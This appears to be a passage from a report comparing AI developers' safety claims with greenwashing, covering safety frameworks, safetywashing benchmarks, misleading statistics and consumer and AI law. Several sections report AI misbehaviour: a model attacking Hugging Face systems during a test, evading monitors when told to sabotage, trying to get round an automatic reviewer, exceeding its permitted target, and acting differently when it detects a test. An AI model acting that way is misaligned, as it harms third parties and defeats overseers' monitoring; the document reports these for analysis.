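AI developers make their most important safety promises in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

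Scores this low partly reflect a demanding standard, since airlines have had decades to develop their procedures. It is fairer to compare AI developers with each other. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median, so most of them could promise considerably more using practices that already exist.

Much of the problem is vague wording. Developers write that they "may consider" pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". Many define their thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure, and all 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Vagueness does more harm in a promise than in a slogan, because if a developer says only that it may consider a pause, no later event can show that it broke its word.

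The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Presumably they argue that a careful developer who stops alone only hands the lead to a careless one. Anthropic explained at length why it loosened its unilateral commitments, but the institute's reviewers were unpersuaded, and one said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

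Zhu traced such changes commitment by commitment through 12 revisions at seven companies. The table shows six of these revisions. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document. The last column is the share of changes that a reader couldn't fully identify from the developer's account of the revision.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
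|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account given |

Across all 12 framework revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, the share that were weakenings drops to a little under half. Zhu's scoring rule slightly favours finding weakness, because it counts a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% figure to 70%.

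Where a developer published an account of its revision, 64% of the changes were either missing from it or described too loosely to show what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a loose description of the right area is counted as enough. By the stricter count, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. OpenAI, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the next version, it said only that it might do so at its discretion, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this.

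Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. The people who write these accounts may simply be proud of what they added. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every change for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

One weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only human who classified the changes, and the independent checks came from versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study. When two other Claude models reclassified a sample, the share of changes not fully identified was 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in Zhu's classification of that sample. The disagreements were mostly over how clear a developer's account had been, so the finding that most changes to old promises weakened them is more reliable than the finding about how many changes were not fully identified.

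These results fit the comparison with green claims only loosely. Sellers were expected to leave old claims in place after the facts changed, but developers did update their frameworks, as ISO 14021 asks companies to do with their claims. However, ISO had in mind claims that become false when technology or a rival's product changes. A developer can make its own promise out of date just by deciding to drop it, and someone who read the old version will keep relying on it unless the company announces the change. The record therefore supports a different expectation, that developers who don't keep a promise would tend to rewrite the policy without announcing it.

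A developer can change a pledge without breaking it, for example by dropping a promise to pause at a threshold that no model has yet reached. There is little evidence on whether developers follow the frameworks they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessments of compliance as limited, partly because little information is public, and cites a study that found developers had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

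### What the indexes can and cannot measure

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known overall grades. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and questionnaire answers. The table shows the results alongside scores for the two parts of the transparency index that deal most directly with safety, each worth five points.

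| Company | Overall safety grade, 2026 | Risk disclosures, 2025 | Mitigation disclosures, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Google DeepMind / Google | C (2.01) | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Not scored | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud / Alibaba | D- (0.87) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
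| xAI | F (0.65) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The safety grades range from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C is more consistent with how the institute graded Anthropic, whose 2.66 it also rounded down.

The two indexes rank the companies in a similar order, which is some evidence that neither is arbitrary. But both rely heavily on what companies publish, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly on both. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its grades also don't apply to any particular product, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

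The Future of Life Institute, whose index grades the companies, also has an interest in the results. It is a nonprofit that accepts donations and campaigns on AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future", and low grades help its case. It openly says the index is meant to put "reputational pressure" on companies. Two of the index's 37 indicators are hard to defend as measures of safety. One gives companies credit for completing the institute's own questionnaire, which four of the nine did not do. The other gives them credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still test its models well. These two indicators probably don't explain the failing grades, since there are 35 others, but outsiders can't calculate their effect because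 the reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential.

Academics run the transparency index, and they disclose a smaller conflict of interest. One of its lead authors, Kevin Klyman, took a role at Google in October 2025. He and his colleagues state that the scores were final before then and that another author reviewed his contributions. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own section on frameworks, so its grades are not fully independent of SaferAI's study of frameworks. Their agreement that the frameworks are weak should therefore count for less than two independent findings would.

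### Whether competition makes the claims worse

Competition has clearly affected developers' safety promises. Several developers' frameworks say they may relax a safeguard if a rival releases a dangerous model without one, or measure the risk of their own model relative to what is already available. Stelling and colleagues worry that such clauses could let standards fall collectively, since each developer could use another's lapse to justify its own. AI developers are at least open about this pressure, whereas a detergent company doesn't usually disclose that it would pollute more if its competitors did.

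For other kinds of claim, the evidence is mixed. The three most transparent companies in the 2025 index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78. Seven better-known developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. The gap may exist because business customers can demand information before they sign a contract, or because the three companies have fewer secrets worth protecting. IBM put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, which suggests that it isn't competing with the largest developers.

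The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues noticed that its five members in the index all scored in the middle. They think these companies want to avoid a very low score but have no incentive to earn a high one. If so, competition limits how little companies disclose as well as how much. The lower limit doesn't hold for every company, since xAI competes with the same companies and scored 14.

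Changes over time don't settle the question either. In Zhu's data, the share of changes that developers did not fully identify rose from 60% in revisions before 2026 to 67% in later ones, while the share that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%. The first comparison covers only eight revisions and the second only 12. California's disclosure law also took effect at the start of 2026, so competition wasn't the only thing that changed. Isolating the effect of competition would require comparing the same developer's claims when a rival was close behind and when none was.

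## Accurate safety claims that still mislead

Clearly false safety claims are rare among AI developers, as clearly false environmental claims were on supermarket products. But ISO 14021 also bans literally true statements if buyers are likely to misinterpret them or if they leave out relevant facts. AI developers can easily make accurate but misleading safety claims because they choose the test, the model to compare with and how to express the difference.

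### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A new model can do better on a safety test because its developer made it safer or because it is more capable overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on common safety tests follow general ability. They used Scholl's word more narrowly than he did, to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

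They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. They put the 12 sets of scores on one scale and found the weighted sum that best separated the models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and again by a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

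ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's safety rank and its capability rank. The result is 1 if the two rankings match exactly, with the safest model also the most capable, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
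| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that aim to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA measured ability at least as well as a typical ability benchmark. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues name Google DeepMind as one developer that reported such a test as a safety result. The test was a part of the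 BBQ bias benchmark included mainly as a contrast to the part that measured bias, and it had a correlation of 0.77 with ability.

The Brier score, a common check on whether a model's confidence is justified, shows how ability gets into a safety measure. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both know exactly how reliable they are. For a model like this, the Brier score is its confidence multiplied by its doubt:

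- weaker model: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24
- stronger model: 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

The stronger model appears about five times better at judging its own reliability only because it knows more. Among the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure that leaves accuracy out.

An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even if scores on it correlate highly with general capability. A model with fewer misconceptions will mislead fewer users, whatever the reason. But the developer misleads people if it credits the gain to safety work, or implies that the model has become less dangerous overall. More capable models did much worse on WMDP, for example, because they knew more that could help someone make a weapon. A developer that reports a single gain in ability as better mathematics, then as truthfulness, then as alignment would also break ISO's rule against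 presenting one improvement as several.

Ren and colleagues tested models that are now more than two years old, but their method also works on recent figures. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes five models' results on an internal test of how often they misbehave while operating a computer. It also lists the models' scores on an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

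| Model | Ability index | Misbehaviour in computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 22.0% |

Without Astra, the two rankings are identical (a correlation of 1), so this test may largely measure ability. Adding Astra lowers the correlation to 0.4, because Astra behaved far better than its ability score would predict. That supports OpenAI's claim to have improved Astra's alignment. But six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra level with Fable 5.1 on its index. If the other models kept their order, the correlation rises to about 0.97, and greater ability could explain Astra's lead. Five models are far too few to decide between these explanations. OpenAI could publish the correlation for a larger group, as Ren and colleagues recommend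 for every new safety test.

*Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, extends the term "safetywashing" to any case where the tests in use systematically overestimate a language model's safety, so it can happen without anyone boasting. The paper distinguishes ordinary "distribution shift", where users ask for things that the test didn't cover, from a "structural decoupling" of test results from real behaviour. More varied questions should help with distribution shift, but they may not help if a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test. The paper describes five mechanisms behind such overestimates and combines them into a Safety Washing Index, a set of criteria for auditors. Its evidence for the mechanisms comes from previously published results, which are enough to show that each one occurs, but not how often it affects developers' claims.

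### More correct answers and more guesses

A developer can also pick the measure on which its model improved. Suppose an old and a new model each answer the same 100 difficult questions of fact:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| New model | 60 | 36 | 4 |

The developer can truthfully announce that accuracy has risen from 50% to 60%, but users will also get 36 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 10. The old model guessed on 10 of the 50 questions it couldn't answer correctly (20%), while the new one guesses on 36 of 40 (90%).

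Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2025), which introduced the company's factual knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, argued that grading only the correct answers encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. The test's main score therefore penalises wrong answers, so the old model in the example would score 40 and the new one 24. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its broader ability index and avoiding guesses a weight of 5%. On that index, the new model would gain 1 point for accuracy and lose 3.5 for guessing.

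The leading models do guess a lot. On the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and a main score of 43. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined to answer about 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it couldn't answer correctly on which it guessed, was therefore nearly three-quarters. Astra had the best main score, 44, and an accuracy of at most 65%, so by the same arithmetic its hallucination rate was at most about 60%.

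In the launch post, OpenAI lists a score of 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark". This doesn't contradict the leaderboard, because OpenAI seems to have tested only how often the model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities. OpenAI calls this "capability-hallucination" in the text but leaves out "capability" in the table. A customer who reads only the table could easily conclude that Astra makes up facts about 4% of the time.

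Readers need both the accuracy and the hallucination rate, because the hallucination rate alone can also mislead. The lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model that answered five out of 100 questions correctly and one wrongly, and declined the other 94, would also have a rate of about 1%, but it would answer too few questions to be useful. Fable 5.1's high rate also makes it look worse than a model that answers 40 questions correctly and 30 wrongly and declines 30, although that model would give more wrong answers than Fable 5.1.

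### "Three times less likely"

OpenAI claims that Astra is "three times less likely" than its predecessor, Sol, to misrepresent its capabilities. The rates were 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra. Under ISO's rule for comparing percentages, OpenAI would have to state the absolute difference of 8 percentage points.

The rule would have been useful on the day of Astra's launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed both rates that afternoon and later changed them back.

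| Version of the post | Sol | Astra | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, later restored | 12.2% | 4.2% | 2.9 | 8.0 points |
| Late afternoon, 3 September | 9.4% | 2.0% | 4.7 | 7.4 points |

Astra's advantage had grown by more than half when measured by the ratio, but had shrunk slightly by ISO's measure. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. That may be true, but Astra's whole score is only a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of questions in this test.

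The number of trials matters most when a developer reports a perfect result. If a model passes all of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (at the usual 95% confidence level). Zero failures in 300 tasks is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of 1%. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get round its automatic reviewer, while Sol tried 0.29% of the time, a reduction of 100%, or 0.29 percentage points.

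Some safety claims give a percentage reduction without the starting rate. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports OpenAI's claim that undesired replies in sensitive conversations fell by 65–80% after an update. A fall from 10% to 2% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.02% are both 80% reductions, but the first would spare far more users.

A correctly calculated improvement can still mislead if the baseline doesn't match how customers use the product. In the computer-use test without OpenAI's automatic reviewer, Astra's rate of misbehaviour was 2.4% and Sol's was 22.0%, a difference of almost 20 points. With the reviewer on, the rates were 1.8% and 4.3%, a difference of 2.5 points. OpenAI had a good reason to test without the reviewer, since it wanted a fair comparison with Anthropic's models, and it published both results. But many customers use the reviewer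 by default, so the smaller improvement is the relevant one for them.

The launch post gives some support to the prediction that developers would favour flattering tests. A Claude model beat Astra in five of the results in the post's tables, all on tests created outside OpenAI. Astra led on every test that OpenAI labelled "internal". OpenAI may choose internal tests that suit its models, or it may train its models to do well at whatever those tests measure, in which case the lead could be real. The post offers weaker evidence for its opening claim that Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Only one of the six rows in the alignment table has scores for another company's models, all of them Anthropic's.

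The five losing results also count in OpenAI's favour, because it could have left them out. Some of the changes Forlini found also favoured its rivals, including higher scores for two Claude models on a healthcare test. It is harder to tell whether developers drop tests on which a new model does badly, because somebody would have to rerun the missing tests.

Meta provides a clearer case of a flattering comparison. In 2025 it denied that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version instead of the released one. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. The scores measured ability, but a developer could also base safety claims about a released model on tests of an unreleased version. ISO 14021 requires a claim to be relevant to the particular product that carries it.

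### Borrowed approval

Implied endorsement violates ISO 14021 and is deceptive under the American green marketing guidelines. According to eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, just using a certifier's name may count as an endorsement.

Developers do name outsiders when they launch a model. In the Astra post, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3. Kamradt calls Astra "the best model we've ever tested", and the next paragraph begins "Astra is our most aligned model". Kamradt's statement is plainly about reasoning, but a hurried reader might think the foundation had also tested the model's alignment.

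Even his praise for Astra's reasoning needs context. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9%, which the foundation confirmed using a non-standard set-up. Forlini reports that Astra scored 63% with the foundation's standard set-up. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, explains that the other set-up preserves the model's reasoning between requests, so it can reuse earlier work. OpenAI mentions the changed settings in a footnote and argues that they better match real use.

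Lee and Uehara suggest that a company can print an environmental group's logo on its packaging if it states next to the logo that 1% of the revenue goes to the group. An AI developer could similarly state what an outside tester tested, whose set-up it used, and that the tester didn't assess safety.

The safety claims in the Astra post rely less on outside approval than the prediction implied. OpenAI quotes customers and testers on coding, legal work and reasoning, but none of them on alignment. It does mention "rigorous internal and external testing" of its safeguards against cyberattacks, but it doesn't name the external testers in the post, so readers can't ask them what they found. Similarly, Digital Watch reports that "independent clinician reviews" confirmed the improvement in ChatGPT's replies. By ISO and IEC's definition, those clinicians were independent only if OpenAI did not control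 their work.

A certificate can give the same false impression. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for the procedures a company uses to manage its AI systems, and outside bodies certify companies that meet it. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The announcement is reasonable because customers learn from it that an auditor has examined how the company manages AI. But the certificate, like one for ISO 14001, does not cover the product, so customers cannot learn from it whether a particular Claude model would refuse to help a criminal.

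ISO has long seen a risk that companies will blur this distinction. In a leaflet for companies with certified quality or environmental management systems, ISO (1998) warned against "false, misleading or confusing claims" in advertising, and it published longer guidance in 2003. Lee and Uehara reject even a mild slogan saying that a company cares about the environment and is certified to ISO 14001. By that standard, "We care about safety and are certified to ISO/IEC 42001" would not belong in a model's launch post. OpenAI mentions no such certificate in its post about Astra, and such claims may be more common in sales material for businesses, where customers ask about certificates.

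### Bad news that developers publish themselves

Developers also publish findings that a company trying to look safe would seem to have good reason to hide. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI disclosed the attack in a report, which Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* links to, and mentioned it again when it launched Astra. In its safety overview, OpenAI adds that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers ask it to carry out sabotage.

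OpenAI's disclosure of the attack is fairly weak evidence of candour, because staying silent would have been risky. Hugging Face could have revealed the attack if OpenAI hadn't, and California's disclosure law was already in force. OpenAI may still have acted out of honesty.

Other bad news makes a model more attractive. OpenAI reports that during one test Astra found and used two previously unknown security flaws. This is alarming if the model gets into the wrong hands, but security companies can also take it as evidence that the product is powerful. Environmental labels have no equivalent, because higher toxicity doesn't make a detergent more attractive to buyers.

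Timing can also make bad news less damaging. Sol was already on sale when OpenAI disclosed how often the model had gone beyond its permitted target. The figure appeared in the announcement of Sol's replacement, Astra, to show how much better Astra was. OpenAI built the test in response to the attack on Hugging Face, so it may not have had the result much sooner. Still, a developer has much less reason to publish such a figure before it has a better model to offer.

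OpenAI's disclosure of a decline in its ability to monitor Astra's reasoning is harder to explain as marketing. The decline wins no customers and undermines one of the company's safeguards, yet OpenAI put it among the seven most important points about the safety of the launch. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company that expects no punishment hides a known failure. OpenAI may have expected researchers to notice if it said nothing, but the disclosure looks at least partly like candour. But in the launch post, OpenAI calls Astra the world's most aligned model in the first sentence and mentions the decline far below, whereas ISO 14021 requires an explanation to be reasonably close to the claim it qualifies.

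A developer's candid disclosure can be exaggerated in news coverage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes Astra in its full headline as a model that "sometimes tries to evade oversight". The summary under the headline omits that OpenAI's evidence for this finding came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade its monitors. A developer that sees its disclosure exaggerated in this way may publish less next time.

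Companies also disclose unfavourable facts in green marketing. Sellers of refrigerators display poor energy ratings because the law requires it, and environmental product declarations list harmful effects alongside other information. Voluntary admissions in advertising are rarer. The best known is probably the outdoor clothing company Patagonia's 2011 newspaper advertisement, "Don't Buy This Jacket", which gave the water use and carbon dioxide emissions from making one of its own jackets. The advertisement still promoted Patagonia, and the admission probably made the company's other environmental claims more believable. If publishing bad results also makes AI developers' other claims more believable, they have a reason to continue even where no law requires it, though mainly with results that would do them little harm.

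## What legal penalties add without an audit

ISO can't punish a company that breaks its rules, but a government can punish one that misleads its customers. The government can require a check before the company publishes a claim, or let the company publish and penalise it if the claim turns out to be false. Penalties are cheaper than checking every claim first, because most claims never need examining. They deter companies only if someone is likely to discover a false claim and the penalty costs the company more than it gained from the claim.

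The European Union planned to use both advance checks and penalties for environmental claims, but its plan for a general advance check has stalled. California and New York rely on penalties for AI safety claims.

### Europe's ban on generic green claims

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which applied from 27 September 2026, extends a list of practices that are unlawful in all circumstances. A company may no longer:

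- display a sustainability label unless a certification scheme or a public authority stands behind it;
- make a generic environmental claim unless it can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" relevant to the claim;
- make a claim about a whole product or business that is true of only one part;
- claim, on the basis of carbon offsets, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions;
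- present something that the law requires of every such product as a special feature of its own.

A claim is generic if the company doesn't explain it clearly and prominently on the same package, advertisement or web page. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a company can still say that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources.

To use a generic phrase, a company needs either the EU Ecolabel, an officially recognised Type I ecolabel or a top rating under another EU law, and the award has to cover what the phrase claims. A class A energy rating supports "energy efficient", but the EU Ecolabel doesn't support "biodegradable" if its criteria for that product don't cover biodegradability. No environmental award is enough for "sustainable" or "responsible", because those words also cover social matters.

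ISO 14021 is stricter than the directive about wording because it bans vague claims even when the company has evidence for them. The washing powder with the EU Ecolabel and the slogan "gentle on our planet" broke the ISO rule, but the directive would probably allow the slogan.

The directive does require outside checks of labels and promises. For a label, someone independent of both the scheme's owner and the company must monitor compliance. That should remove many logos from shops, because almost half of EU ecolabels have very weak or no verification, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*.

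Under this directive, a company that promises to improve its environmental performance, for instance to be climate neutral by 2040, needs a realistic public plan with measurable, dated targets and the resources to meet them. An independent expert must regularly verify its progress, and consumers must be able to see the findings. AI developers' safety frameworks contain promises that are at least as important, but the directive has no comparable rule for them.

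Specific claims about the present need no outside check. A company can print "100% recycled plastic" on a bottle without asking anyone, and it is then up to a national authority to notice the claim and challenge it.

The bans on generic wording cover only environmental claims, so a developer can still call a model "aligned" without explaining the word. But the older consumer law that the directive amends forbids companies from misleading consumers about a product's risks or the results of tests on it. A developer that misreported a safety test to European consumers could already be breaking that law. The law does not cover claims made only to business customers.

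It is too early to tell how well the new bans work. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups that supports the bans, complained the day after they were due to apply that too many governments had not yet put them into national law. A directive binds governments, so authorities in those countries generally can't enforce the bans against companies yet. The EU Retail Platform's *Updated Q&A on the Directive on empowering consumers for the green transition* (2026) describes official guidance on two other practical problems: old stock already on shelves and brand names that imply an environmental benefit. Under that guidance, authorities should judge such names by how an average consumer would understand them.

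### The advance check that stalled

The Green Claims Directive, which the European Commission proposed in March 2023, would have filled the gap for specific claims. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, companies would have had to base explicit claims on recognised scientific evidence, consider the product's life cycle, and have an accredited independent body verify the claims before publication.

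Parliament backed the proposal in March 2024 by 467 votes to 65. National governments wanted a simplified procedure for less complex claims, with no outside verifier. Negotiators met twice in 2025, but on 20 June the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the third meeting never took place.

Thierry Libaert, a member of an EU advisory committee, describes the proposed Green Claims Directive as already withdrawn (Libaert, in *Withdrawal of the Green Claims Directive*). The European Parliament reports more exactly that the Commission announced an intention to withdraw it, and that the Commission's 2026 work programme still listed it as pending. Either way, companies do not have the duty the directive would create. In August, Gros (2026) wrote in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that only half of the EU's two-part system had survived, so companies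 face restrictions on their claims but have no clear way to prove those claims.

According to Libaert, critics thought the proposal too burdensome, companies overwhelmingly found its scope too broad, and experts disputed the methods for calculating environmental footprints. The last objection matters most for AI, where test methods are even less settled.

### Canada's law and the claims that disappeared

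In June 2024 Canada put the burden of proof on companies without requiring an audit. Under its amended Competition Act, a company that claims an environmental benefit for a product must base the claim on an "adequate and proper test". It must substantiate a claim about the business itself, such as "net zero by 2050", using an internationally recognised method. The maximum penalty for a first offence is the greater of C$10 million and three times the benefit gained from the claim. If that benefit can't reasonably be calculated, the maximum is the greater of C$10 million and 3% of worldwide revenue.

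Some companies responded by deleting their claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers that had advertised its plans to reach net zero, removed almost everything from its website as the amendments became law, because it said the new requirements were unclear. In 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada dropped its target of providing C$500 billion in sustainable finance. It cited the new law and said it might not have measured some of this finance appropriately.

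The oil producers' withdrawal is more worrying than the bank's. The bank rechecked its own figures and found a possible fault, as a substantiation rule is meant to make companies do. The oil producers deleted true and false statements together, so readers lost the accurate information and never learned which statements were false.

In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government said that parts of the rules were creating uncertainty for investors and leading some companies to slow their environmental efforts. It introduced a bill to remove the requirement for an internationally recognised method and the right of private parties to bring greenwashing cases before the Competition Tribunal. The bill kept the testing requirement for products.

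### What California and New York forbid

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most computationally demanding AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

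SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to cover only single incidents in which a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would not normally break the law, even if the chatbot harmed many of them.

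SB 53 exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a sincere executive with no evidence might still be liable. But the law has no general rule like ISO's or Canada's that a company must have evidence before it makes a claim. The state has to show that a statement was false or misleading, and an unsupported claim may be neither.

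SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The fines apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must also obey the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for them if they break it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption.

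SB 53 also makes safety promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and can be fined if it doesn't. Before this, a developer that broke such a promise risked mainly its reputation. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it could comply by reporting that none did.

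ISO 14021 bans claims that depend on confidential evidence, but California lets a developer make such claims and black out trade secrets in the supporting document. The developer must keep the full version for five years and, where it safely can, describe and justify what it removed. The public can't check the hidden part, but an investigator may be able to.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains a similar ban on false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment reduced these figures from $10 million and $30 million.

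Unlike California, New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file it or to correct false information. A year's delay would cost only $365,000, but the rule does address claims that companies leave uncorrected after the facts change. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November 2026. California has no such unit. Neither state requires an outside audit, which Illinois will require from 2028.

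### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

Vaguely worded promises can be hard to enforce. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides.

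OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop any such model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group found no sign that OpenAI had applied them before release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the wording was ambiguous.

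Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, its defence has a weakness because the company wrote the promise, interpreted it, and decided whether the model met the condition. It said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule, so a developer with a loosely worded framework has an easier defence than one with a precise framework.

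California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or fine over this release seems to have followed. In September, the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but had not published them for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to settle, because anyone can look for a missing document, whereas deciding whether a model is autonomous takes expert judgement.

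### Three cases with figures

American authorities have had more success with claims about narrower AI products, where they had a number to test. They brought these three cases under ordinary consumer law.

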